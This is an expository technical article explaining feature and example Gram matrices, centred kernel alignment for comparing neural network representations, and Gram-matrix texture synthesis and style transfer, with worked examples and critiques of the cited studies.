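# Comparing neural network activations with Gram matrices and kernel alignment, and probing classifiers by matching activation statistics

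## Activation matrices and the two kinds of Gram matrix

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list ("terrier", "fire engine" and so on). Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. The settings for these steps, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs rather than from a programmer's rules. Between the pixels and the scores, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Some researchers compare activations to find out whether two images produce the same statistics inside one network. Others want to know whether two networks, given the same set of images, represent the same ones as similar. Both comparisons use a table of inner products called a Gram matrix, but each uses a different one, and the two are easy to confuse when reading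 a paper.

### From an image to a matrix

Most work on this subject uses convolutional networks, which consist of layers that each take the previous layer's output as input. Each layer has a set of filters (or channels), which are small blocks of weights that slide over the input. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by its weights and adds up the products. The filter's activation at that position is this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A filter in an early layer may have high activations along vertical edges. A filter several layers later takes in the activations of many earlier filters and can respond to larger patterns, such as fur or brickwork.

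*Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) uses VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers and 5 pooling layers. Each pooling layer shrinks the grid of positions by merging every 2 × 2 block into one position. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the first layer has 64 filters and 50,176 positions. After the fourth pooling layer, there are 512 filters and only 14 × 14 = 196 positions.

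A layer's responses form the activation matrix $X$. From here on, rows are samples and columns are filters, so $n$ samples and $p$ filters give an $n \times p$ matrix. When we compute the statistics of a single image, the samples are the positions in that image. When we compare networks, the samples are whole images, or other examples, from a dataset. Each image then has to fill one row, so for a convolutional layer we either average each filter over all positions or give every filter at every position its own column. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) treat each column as a neuron and point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images.

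### Two tables of inner products

The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. You can take inner products between the columns of an activation matrix or between its rows.

The feature Gram matrix, $X^\top X$, contains the inner products of the columns of $X$. It has one row and one column per filter, and its entry $(i,j)$ is the sum, over all samples, of filter $i$'s activation times filter $j$'s. This entry is large when the two filters are active on the same samples. The example Gram matrix, $XX^\top$, contains the inner products of the rows of $X$. It has one row and one column per example, and its entry $(i,j)$ measures how similar the layer's activations are for examples $i$ and $j$.

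A small case makes the difference concrete. Take three examples and two filters:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The negative entries, included here for convenience, arise when one subtracts averages, as explained below. In their work on textures, Gatys and colleagues store filters as rows, so their $FF^\top$ is $X^\top X$ here.

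### The identity that links them

Now suppose a second network, with a single filter, gives the same three examples the activations $Y = (1, 0, -1)^\top$. One way to compare the networks is to take every filter of the first with every filter of the second, compute the inner product, square it and add up the squares. Another is to build an example Gram matrix for each network and compare the two tables entry by entry. The two routes always give the same number:

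$$\|X^\top Y\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big[(XX^\top)(YY^\top)\big].$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. For any matrix $A$, the sum of squared entries equals $\mathrm{tr}(A^\top A)$, so setting $A = X^\top Y$ turns the left side of the identity into $\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top X X^\top Y)$. Moving the first factor of a product to the end does not change the trace, so this equals $\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)$. Because both example Gram matrices are symmetric, this trace is also the sum over all $i,j$ of $(XX^\top)_{ij}(YY^\top)_{ij}$, which is the entry-by-entry comparison.

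For the matrices above, the filter route gives

$$X^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0 + (-1)(-1) \\ 0\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 0 + (-1)(-1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 2^2 + 1^2 = 5.$$

For the example route, the second network's table is

$$YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying it entry by entry with $XX^\top$ leaves four non-zero products, $1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5$.

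Setting $Y = X$ in the identity shows that $X^\top X$ and $XX^\top$ have the same Frobenius norm. For the small matrix, both squared norms are 10. The identity also lets us compute the same quantity from a smaller matrix. With 10,000 images and two layers of 64 filters, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ each have 100 million entries, while $X^\top Y$ has 4,096.

### Same filters, or same images

By this identity, the choice between the tables does not affect the result when comparing two networks on shared examples. But the tables differ in what the two things being compared must have in common.

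The Gram loss, which Gatys and colleagues use to synthesise textures, is the squared difference between the feature Gram matrices of two images, summed over chosen layers. It subtracts the matrices entry by entry, so filter $i$ must be the same filter in both, and both images must therefore go through the same network. The images can be unrelated, because summing over positions has already removed the rows of the activation matrix. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a normalised comparison of example Gram matrices. Entry $(i,j)$ of these matrices corresponds to images $i$ and $j$, so both networks must receive the same images in the same order, but they can have very different numbers of filters.

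Two networks are hard to compare filter by filter because the order of filters in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the filters, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's output unchanged. A filter in one network may also have no counterpart in the other. Kornblith and colleagues review two earlier attempts at matching. Li and colleagues (2015) looked for the pairing of individual neurons that maximised their correlations. Wang and colleagues (2018) searched for subsets of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other by linear combination, and found that the largest matching subsets in intermediate layers were very small. Neuroscientists face a harder version of the problem, since a model's units and the channels of a brain scan are different kinds of things. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing tables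 of dissimilarities between stimuli instead of matching units.

Rotating the rows of $X$ can change $X^\top X$ while leaving $XX^\top$ unchanged. For example, rotating each row of the small $X$ by 90 degrees gives the rows $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(1,-1)$. The three examples keep their lengths and the angles between them, so $XX^\top$ stays the same. But the off-diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ go from 1 to −1, and the squared differences between the old and new feature Gram matrices sum to 8.

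### Kernels and centring

The inner product is one of many usable similarity scores. A kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that scores the similarity of two vectors and equals an inner product $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x')$ after some mapping $\Phi$ into a feature space. For the linear kernel, $\Phi$ leaves the vectors unchanged, so the score is the ordinary inner product. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Its feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but $\Phi$ never has to be computed because the formula uses only the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The kernel matrix $K$ has entries $K_{ij} = k(x_i,x_j)$, and for the linear kernel it is $XX^\top$. Kornblith and colleagues found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments and used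 the linear one by default.

Centring means subtracting from each column its mean over the samples. The columns of $X$ and $Y$ above already sum to zero. Adding 10 to every entry of $Y$ gives $(11, 10, 9)$. All entries of $YY^\top$ then lie between 81 and 121, and the three examples look nearly identical, although the differences between them have not changed. When a kernel's $\Phi$ is only implicit, we cannot subtract the mean vector directly, but we can get the same result from the kernel matrix alone by subtracting from each entry its row mean and column mean, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. In matrix form this is $HKH$, with $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

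Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) argue in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* that centring matters. In their example, every point is either at $(-1,0)$ with label −1 or at $(1,0)$ with label +1. A vertical line separates the classes perfectly, so the kernel $x^\top x' + 1$ should agree fully with a kernel built from the labels. They measure agreement by alignment, which is the inner product of the two kernels divided by the product of their norms. Without centring, the alignment is only 0.71 when the classes are the same size, but with centring it is 1 whatever their relative sizes. They also measured how well various kernels' alignment with the labels correlated with their accuracy on five datasets. On four of them, uncentred alignment did almost as well as centred alignment or somewhat worse. On the fifth, Splice, its correlation with accuracy was −0.45,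 compared with 0.95 for centred alignment.

Gatys and colleagues describe the entries of their feature Gram matrices as correlations, but they do not centre the activations by subtracting the means. Since activations in VGG-19 are also never negative, each entry reflects both how active the filters are on average and how far they vary together.

### Which changes should not count

A similarity score is invariant to a change in the activations if it comes out the same before and after. Each Gram matrix has its own built-in invariances:

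| Change to $X$ | Feature Gram matrix $X^\top X$ | Example Gram matrix $XX^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows | same | same entries, reordered |
| Rotate the columns, $XU$ with $U^\top U = I$ | $U^\top X^\top X U$ | same |
| Scale everything, $\alpha X$ | multiplied by $\alpha^2$ | multiplied by $\alpha^2$ |
| Any invertible linear map, $XA$ | $A^\top X^\top X A$ | $XAA^\top X^\top$ |

"Rotation" means any orthogonal transformation, including reflections and reordering of filters. It is fairly uncontroversial that a measure for comparing networks should be invariant to rotation and overall scale. The example Gram matrix is unchanged by rotation, and dividing by norms removes the effect of scale.

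Kornblith and colleagues reject the view that a score should ignore all invertible linear maps (the last row of the table), which they attribute to Raghu and colleagues (2017). There is a reasonable argument for that view: if $A$ transforms the activations, the next layer can apply $A^{-1}$ before its own weights and produce the same output. But a score with this invariance can fail to distinguish different representations, as the small matrices illustrate. The two columns of $X$ span every possible centred list of three numbers, so any other centred $3 \times 2$ matrix with independent columns is $XA$ for some invertible $A$, and the score has the same value for all of these matrices. The general theorem is that when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, such a score is the same for all representations of full rank. This is common with wide layers and modest datasets.

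Kornblith and colleagues also object that the size of different directions in activation space carries information. Networks that start training from different random weights end up with similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and a score invariant to every invertible linear map would discard that agreement. A score that ignores rotations and a separate scaling of each filter has the same problem, because any invertible matrix factors into a rotation, a separate scaling of each axis and another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues choose to ignore only rotations and a single overall scaling. I think the case against full linear invariance is strong, but a drawback of their choice is that two sets of activations that lead to identical outputs from the next layer can still get a score below 1.

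### Two lineages

The feature Gram matrix comes from research on visual texture. In 1962 the vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if the joint statistics of their pixels match up to some order. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) write in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* that Julesz and his colleagues proposed in 1973 that pairs of pixels were enough, then refuted this in 1978 with textures that looked different but had matching statistics up to third order. Portilla and Simoncelli kept the idea of pairwise statistics but computed them on the outputs of oriented filters at several scales. *A survey of exemplar-based texture synthesis* (Raad, Davy and colleagues, 2018) counts about 700 numbers in their model. Gatys and colleagues then replaced the hand-designed filters with those of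 VGG-19 and used the feature Gram matrix as the only statistic.

The example Gram matrix comes from kernel methods. *On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues, 2001) introduced alignment to measure how well a kernel suits a learning task. Cortes and colleagues added centring, and Kornblith and colleagues applied centred alignment to neural networks, alongside the similarity matrices of Kriegeskorte and colleagues. The feature and example approaches are sometimes combined. For instance, *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) computed feature Gram matrices for 5,640 texture photographs, then a 5,640 × 5,640 table of the distances between them. Clustering these Gram matrices recovered at most about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information in the human-assigned texture categories.

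## Synthesising an image that matches a Gram matrix

To synthesise a texture, Gatys and colleagues take a photograph of one, such as a bed of pebbles, and search for a different image with nearly the same feature Gram matrices in VGG-19. The search goes like this:

1. Pass the photograph through VGG-19 and store the feature Gram matrix of each chosen layer.
2. Fill a new image with random pixel values, pass it through the same network and compute its Gram matrices.
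3. Compute the Gram loss between the two sets of matrices.
4. Work back through the network, layer by layer, to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. This procedure, called backpropagation, normally serves to adjust a network's weights during training.
5. Change the pixels so as to reduce the loss, compute the image's new Gram matrices and return to step 3.

The weights stay fixed, and only the pixels change. Each random starting image leads to a different synthetic texture. Starting from a plain grey image would not work, because its activations would be the same at every position (apart from the borders). Every pixel would then get the same adjustment, and the image would stay flat.

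Gatys and colleagues also replaced VGG-19's maximum pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, with average pooling, because this gave cleaner images. They rescaled the weights so that each filter's activation averages 1 over images and positions. Otherwise, filters with large activations would dominate the Gram matrix. Rescaling need not change the network's output, because if a filter's activations double, halving the next layer's weights on that filter cancels the effect.

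### The loss and its gradient

Take a layer $l$ with $p_l$ filters and $n_l$ positions. Let $G_l = X_l^\top X_l$ be the photograph's feature Gram matrix and $\hat G_l = \hat X_l^\top \hat X_l$ that of the image under construction. The Gram loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_l w_l E_l, \qquad E_l = \frac{1}{4\,n_l^2\,p_l^2}\,\|\hat G_l - G_l\|_F^2,$$

where $w_l$ is 1 for the layers to match and 0 for the rest. Each entry of a Gram matrix is a sum over $n_l$ positions, so dividing by $n_l$ gives the average product of two filters' activations. There are $p_l^2$ entries, so $E_l$ is a quarter of the mean squared difference between these averages. (It is also a kernel-based distance between two sets of activation vectors.)

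The divisor affects how much each layer counts. In their own syntheses, de Paolis and colleagues divide by $4n_lp_l^2$ instead. They reason that if the activations in both images were standardised random noise, the expected squared difference would grow in proportion to $n_l$. This is right for chance differences, but if the average products of the two images really differ, the squared difference grows in proportion to $n_l^2$, which makes the original divisor the natural one. For a 224 × 224 image, the first layer has 256 times as many positions as the fourth pooling layer, so switching divisors changes their relative weight by a factor of 256.

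To get the gradient for one layer, drop the subscript and write $D = \hat G - G$. A small change $d\hat X$ in the activations changes the Gram matrix by

$$d\hat G = d\hat X^\top \hat X + \hat X^\top d\hat X.$$

The sum of squares $\|D\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(DD)$ then changes by $2\,\mathrm{tr}(D\,d\hat G)$. The two terms of $d\hat G$ are transposes of each other and $D$ is symmetric, so they contribute equally, for a total of $4\,\mathrm{tr}(D\hat X^\top d\hat X)$. The 4 cancels the one in the divisor:

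$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \hat X} = \frac{1}{n^2p^2}\,\hat X(\hat G - G).$$

In the gradient's row for position $k$, the entry for filter $i$ is proportional to $\sum_j \hat X_{kj}(\hat G_{ji} - G_{ji})$. Wherever filter $j$ is active, its term in this sum lowers filter $i$'s activation if the two filters are active together too often in the new image, and raises it if they are active together too rarely. Where a filter's activation is zero because its weighted sum is negative, a small change in that weighted sum doesn't alter the activation, so backpropagation sets the gradient entry to zero. The 2015 paper prints the formula with $G - \hat G$, which has the wrong sign and would increase the loss. *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) gives the correct sign.

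As an example, suppose that in the photograph each of two filters is active at its own position, while in the new image filter 2 is active at both:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat G - G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat X(\hat G - G) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

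The lower left activation is zero, so its gradient entry becomes zero too. The largest remaining entry is for the surplus activation, filter 2 at position 1. Subtracting half of the gradient matrix from $\hat X$ leaves 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the sum of squared differences falls from 3 to 1.125. Further steps raise the diagonal back towards 1. The real algorithm can change activations only indirectly, by changing pixels.

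### Arrangement and scale

If $x_k$ is the column of activations at position $k$, the feature Gram matrix is a sum with one term per position:

$$G = \sum_k x_k x_k^\top.$$

The order of the terms does not matter, so any rearrangement of the positions gives the same $G$. Equivalently, a permutation matrix $P$ satisfies $P^\top P = I$, so $(PX)^\top(PX) = X^\top X$.

The arrangement of pixels still matters within the patch of the image that each activation depends on. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so they have to fit together. In the first layer of VGG-19 the patch is 3 × 3 pixels. Each later convolution or pooling step widens it, to 6 × 6 at the first pooling layer, 52 × 52 at the third and 124 × 124 at the fourth. A layer's Gram matrix constrains structure up to roughly the layer's patch size and leaves the layout beyond that largely free.

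The choice of layers therefore sets the scale at which the copy resembles the original. When Gatys and colleagues matched only the first layer, they got images with little structure, close to noise with the original's mix of spatial frequencies. Adding layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced textures that they judged almost indistinguishable from the originals, and adding more brought no improvement. When they used a photograph of a scene, they got a feature-matched scramble, an image with the photograph's feature statistics in a different spatial arrangement. Its intact fragments grew larger as they included more layers.

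The synthetic images show that VGG-19 does not discard position entirely. A yellow box in the bottom left corner of a source photograph appeared near the same corner in the synthetic versions. Gatys and colleagues traced this to filters active only along the image's edges, perhaps because VGG-19 surrounds each layer's input with zeros. Such a filter's products with other filters carry some information about location even after summing.

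Matching the Gram matrices of every layer up to the fourth pooling layer fixes about 852,000 numbers, since a symmetric $p \times p$ matrix has $p(p+1)/2$ distinct entries. That is more than five times the number of colour values in a 224 × 224 image. Many of these numbers are redundant, since using one layer per scale cuts the count to about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. Keeping 64 principal components per layer reduces it to about 10,000. Matching only the 1,024 filter averages from those layers, with no products between filters, still produced what Gatys and colleagues call interesting textures. Synthesis sometimes failed on very regular man-made patterns, such as brick walls, even with the 177,000 numbers.

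Style transfer, which redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, adds a content term to the Gram loss. The content term is half the squared difference between the activation matrices of the photograph and the new image. It compares them position by position, so it preserves the layout that the Gram loss ignores. Gatys and colleagues minimise $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$, where the style term is the Gram loss between the new image and the painting. They match content at one layer in the fourth of VGG-19's five blocks and style at the first layer of every block. Usually no image minimises both terms, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ sets the balance between them. At $10^{-4}$ the result is a texture made from the painting with hardly any trace of the photograph, and at $10^{-1}$ it is the photograph with little of the painting's style. If the content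 layer is too early, the photograph's fine detail survives and the painting's texture looks laid over it.

### Object information in Gram matrices

A feature-matched scramble can break up the objects in a photograph, but Gram matrices may still carry information about what the objects are. Gatys and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train VGG-19. For each of the network's five pooling layers, they computed the Gram matrix of every training photograph and trained a linear classifier, which scores each category by a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. They measured the classifiers' accuracy on photographs held out from training.

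Accuracy rose from layer to layer. At the fifth pooling layer, the correct category was among the classifier's five highest scores for 87.7% of photographs, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself on the same photographs. Gatys and colleagues plot the results for the earlier layers but give a number only for this one. Their explanation is that convolutional filters respond to a pattern wherever it appears and that an object's category does not depend on its location. A classifier should therefore be able to identify the category without knowing where the patterns are.

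The result shows that the late Gram matrices contain almost all the category information that VGG-19 extracts, in a form a linear classifier can use. The layout of an object's parts may still matter, because an activation at the fifth pooling layer can depend on a patch of 268 × 268 pixels, larger than the 224 × 224 photographs in the test. A single filter could already encode that a head sits above a body, and summing over positions would not remove this. The result also does not show that VGG-19 itself uses the information in this form, since the linear classifier is a separate model with about 131,000 inputs. Running the original classifier on scrambled images tests this more directly.

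### Textures from untrained filters

In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016) synthesised textures from a single untrained convolutional layer. This contradicted what Gatys and colleagues had concluded a year earlier, that training on ImageNet gave VGG-19 filters that capture what textures look like. They had based that conclusion on the good textures they got from the trained network and the failure of synthesis when they used the same architecture with random weights. Gatys and Bethge co-wrote both papers.

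Most of their networks used either 363 or 3,267 filters of 11 × 11 pixels. In some networks the filters were random, and in others they came from a mathematical basis (sines and cosines) or from clusters of patches in natural images. Another network with random filters combined eight filter sizes, from 3 × 3 to 55 × 55, with 128 filters of each size.

Random filters worked at least as well as filters derived from natural images. The network with eight filter sizes was clearly better than those with one, and across 20 textures it was often comparable to VGG-19, particularly on regular patterns such as brick walls and grids. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also cut ten patches from each of ten textures and compared the patches' Gram matrices. The random networks separated patches of the same texture from patches of different textures about as well as VGG-19 did, while raw pixel values did not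 separate them at all.

They suspect that the random-weight test in 2015 failed because the optimiser stopped too early. In their runs they multiplied the loss by $10^7$ to prevent this. The optimiser can also fail to reach the minimum with trained weights. For the grid patterns, images from the random network with eight sizes had a lower VGG-19 Gram loss than images made by minimising that loss directly.

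*On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer Neural Networks* (2016) studies the random single-layer models mathematically. Some of their success follows from simple algebra if one leaves out the step that sets negative sums to zero. An 11 × 11 colour patch consists of 363 numbers. Put the patches in the rows of a matrix $Q$ and the filters in the columns of $W$. Then $X = QW$, and the feature Gram matrix is

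$$G = W^\top (Q^\top Q)\, W.$$

If the 363 filters are linearly independent, as random ones almost always are, $W$ is invertible. Two images then have the same $G$ exactly when they have the same $Q^\top Q$, the table of products of pixel values within an 11 × 11 window, so every such set of filters, trained or random, defines the same target. Going from 363 to 3,267 filters would add no constraints in this simplified case, but Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found that more filters generally gave better textures. The zeroing step therefore probably helps by making the Gram matrix depend on more than pairwise pixel products.

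A synthesis method should produce varied new samples, but the random networks' samples vary less than VGG-19's. In some deeper random networks, Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues saw the optimiser reproduce the source texture exactly. An exact copy has zero loss and looks perfect, so a method can score well on appearance partly by staying close to the original.

Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2017) concluded in *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* that high-quality textures can be generated without depth, pooling or training. A convincing synthetic texture is therefore weak evidence about what a network learned. To credit the training, one would have to run the same synthesis with random weights, check that the optimiser worked properly in both cases, and find that the trained network produced better textures.

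### Comparison with human texture perception

De Paolis and colleagues clustered 5,640 texture photographs by their Gram matrices to test whether networks that are better models of human vision also group textures more as people do. They used five layers from each of 12 convolutional networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and several ResNets and DenseNets. They scored each layer by how much information its clusters gave about the 47 human-assigned classes, such as "striped" and "woven". The score rose with depth in most networks.

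They then compared each network's best score with its score on Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts recordings from the primate visual system and object-recognition behaviour. They found no significant relationship. The correlation was −0.13 with the overall score (p = 0.68), −0.17 with the neural benchmarks and −0.03 with the behavioural ones. For four areas of the visual cortex, it ranged from −0.26 to −0.06.

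This is evidence against a strong link, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. With 12 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in size to reach significance at the 5% level, and ten of the 12 belong to three families. The choice of layers may also have lowered Inception-v3's score. De Paolis and colleagues took all five of its layers from the opening convolutions, before the network's main blocks, and deeper layers tended to do better.

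*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared VGG-19 with three vision transformers: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINO-v2, trained without labels; and iGPT, trained to predict the next pixel. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and, at each layer, can combine information from any of them, however far apart. The team made three synthetic versions of each of the 5,640 photographs, one with the algorithm of Gatys and colleagues, one with Portilla and Simoncelli's model, and one with a much cruder model that matches a statistic of 2 × 2 blocks of black and white pixels.

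They also showed 51 people three images at a time for 200 milliseconds. Two images were of the same type (originals, say) and one was of another, and participants had to pick the odd one out. People easily told the crude textures from the rest but often confused the other types. To measure how similar two types were for a network, the team took each image's nearest neighbour among images of one type and checked how close the corresponding images were in the other type. They then correlated the resulting scores with human accuracy over the six possible pairs of types:

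| | iGPT | DINO-v2 | CLIP | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human accuracy | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| p-value | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.15 |

De Paolis and colleagues conclude that transformers are better aligned with human texture perception, probably because of their architecture. The correlations fit that conclusion, but each is calculated from only six points, three of which involve the crude textures that people found easy to spot. The difference between 0.66 and 0.96 is not significant in a rough test that treats the correlations as independent. VGG-19 is also the only convolutional network in the comparison, and it differs from the transformers in its training objective as well as its architecture.

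The study also reveals little about Gram matrices, because it compares activations directly. VGG-19's activations for the originals were almost unrelated to those for the versions made with the algorithm of Gatys and colleagues. Its Gram matrices for the two types would have been nearly identical, since the algorithm makes those matrices match. Spatial arrangement may explain the low similarity. The team describe averaging the transformers' activations over patches but mention no such step for VGG-19. If they did not average VGG-19's activations over positions, a synthetic texture's activations would differ from its source's simply because its parts had moved.

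## What equal Gram matrices do and do not guarantee

Two images with equal Gram matrices can still have different activations, sometimes different enough to change the picture's brightness and contrast. A Gram matrix ignores the order of positions, so we can work out which differences in activations it allows by treating each image, at a given layer, as an unordered set of activation vectors, one per position.

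### The Gram loss as a distance between sets

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of samples are. It maps every sample into a kernel's feature space, averages each set there and takes the distance between the two averages. For samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_m$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \Big\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Phi(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \Phi(y_j)\Big\|^2.$$

Multiplying out the square leaves only inner products, which the kernel $k$ computes. The result is the average of $k$ over pairs within the first set, plus the average over pairs within the second, minus twice the average over pairs with one member from each set.

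Li, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, proved that the Gram loss at one layer is a squared MMD with the kernel $k(x,y) = (x^\top y)^2$, up to a constant. They expand the squared difference of the Gram matrices and regroup the sums by pairs of positions. A shorter route starts from the kernel's feature space. Writing out the square gives

$$(x^\top y)^2 = \sum_{i,j} (x_i x_j)(y_i y_j),$$

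which is the inner product of the tables $xx^\top$ and $yy^\top$. So $\Phi(x) = xx^\top$, and its average over the $n$ positions of an image is $G/n$. For two images of the same size,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\|\hat G - G\|_F^2 = 4p^2E,$$

where $E$ is the layer's loss and $p$ its number of filters. In the earlier example with two filters and two positions, the squared differences summed to 3, so the squared MMD is 3/4. The kernel route gives the same number: the pairs within the new image sum to 7, those within the photograph to 2 and those across to 3, and $(7 + 2 - 2\cdot 3)/4 = 3/4$.

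Equal Gram matrices guarantee that every weighted sum of filters has the same mean square in both images, because the mean of $(w^\top x)^2$ is $w^\top G w/n$ for any weights $w$. A filter that is zero everywhere in one image must therefore be zero everywhere in the other. If activations are never negative, as in VGG-19, two filters that are never active together in one image are never active together in the other.

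Li and colleagues conclude that style transfer aligns the distributions of activations in two images. The Gram loss does this only in part. It corresponds to MMD with the kernel $(x^\top y)^2$, and this MMD can be zero even when the two distributions differ. With some other kernels, including the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

### What the quadratic kernel misses

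Flipping the sign of a vector leaves $xx^\top$ unchanged, so a set of vectors and its negation have the same Gram matrix. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (Huang and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of one set with every vector at $(1,\dots,1)$ and another with every vector at $(-1,\dots,-1)$, which have zero Gram loss between them. This can happen with activations taken before a ReLU, but not with activations that are never negative.

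A second ambiguity remains even then. Suppose that one filter has activations $(2,2,2,2)$ at four positions in one image and $(0,0,0,4)$ in another. The mean square is 4 in both cases, so the Gram matrices, here single numbers, are equal. But the first filter output is uniform, with mean 2 and variance 0, while the second has mean 1 and variance 3. The mean square is always the variance plus the square of the mean, and here $0 + 2^2 = 3 + 1^2$. With several filters, the same relation holds between matrices:

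$$\frac{1}{n}G = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top,$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of filter means and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which contains the average products of the centred activations.

In *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017) attribute the drift in brightness and contrast often seen across synthetic textures to this trade-off. They found that the drift got worse in larger outputs, and that tuning the settings for each image reduced it but didn't remove it.

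They also searched for the trade-off numerically with up to 64 filters, drawing means, covariances and new target variances at random. They report finding a solution in every case. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because a filter's variance can never exceed its mean square and some random targets would. Their conclusion still holds, because if the means change to $\mu'$, the Gram matrix stays the same provided the covariance becomes $G/n - \mu'\mu'^\top$. This is a valid covariance matrix as long as it has no negative eigenvalues, which is true for any small enough change in the means if $\Sigma$ is invertible. This does not establish whether some image produces the new activations, particularly when several layers have to match at once, but the visible drift suggests that the optimiser can often find such images.

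Fixing the means as well as the Gram matrix prevents a trade-off between mean and variance, but it does not determine the shape of the distribution. For instance, $(1,4,4)$ and $(2,2,5)$ both have mean 3 and variance 2, but their cubes sum to 129 and 141.

### Other statistics to match

Several alternatives to the Gram matrix distinguish at least one of these pairs. The table gives each measure's value for a single filter. The rows use different units, so it matters only whether an entry is zero.

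| What is compared | $(2,2,2,2)$ and $(0,0,0,4)$ | $(1,4,4)$ and $(2,2,5)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squares (Gram matrix), squared difference | 0 | 0 |
| Means, squared difference | 1 | 0 |
| Variances (centred covariance), squared difference | 9 | 0 |
| Means and standard deviations, sum of squared differences | 4 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, kernel $(x^\top y + 1)^2$ | 2 | 0 |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$ | 1.35 | 0.46 |
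| Sorted activations, mean squared difference | 4 | 2 |

Comparing means is the same as using MMD with the linear kernel. Comparing centred covariances preserves which filters vary together but loses the means, so $(2,2,2,2)$ and $(5,5,5,5)$ would count as equal. *Diversified Texture Synthesis with Feed-forward Networks* (2017) trains one network to generate many textures and partially centres the activations by subtracting the mean of all activations in a layer before computing the Gram matrix. Without this step, the losses and gradients differed so much between textures that the network seemed to learn the overall scale of each Gram matrix instead of what distinguished the textures.

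Matching each filter's mean and standard deviation settles the trade-off for single filters but ignores their co-occurrence. Adding a constant $c$ to the quadratic kernel keeps both kinds of information, because

$$(x^\top y + c)^2 = (x^\top y)^2 + 2c\,x^\top y + c^2.$$

The first term contributes the Gram loss, the second contributes $2c$ times the squared difference of the means, and the last cancels. With $c > 0$, two images at zero distance have the same means and the same covariances. The Gaussian kernel is sensitive to every difference between distributions, although a badly chosen $\sigma$ can make some differences contribute too little to matter in practice.

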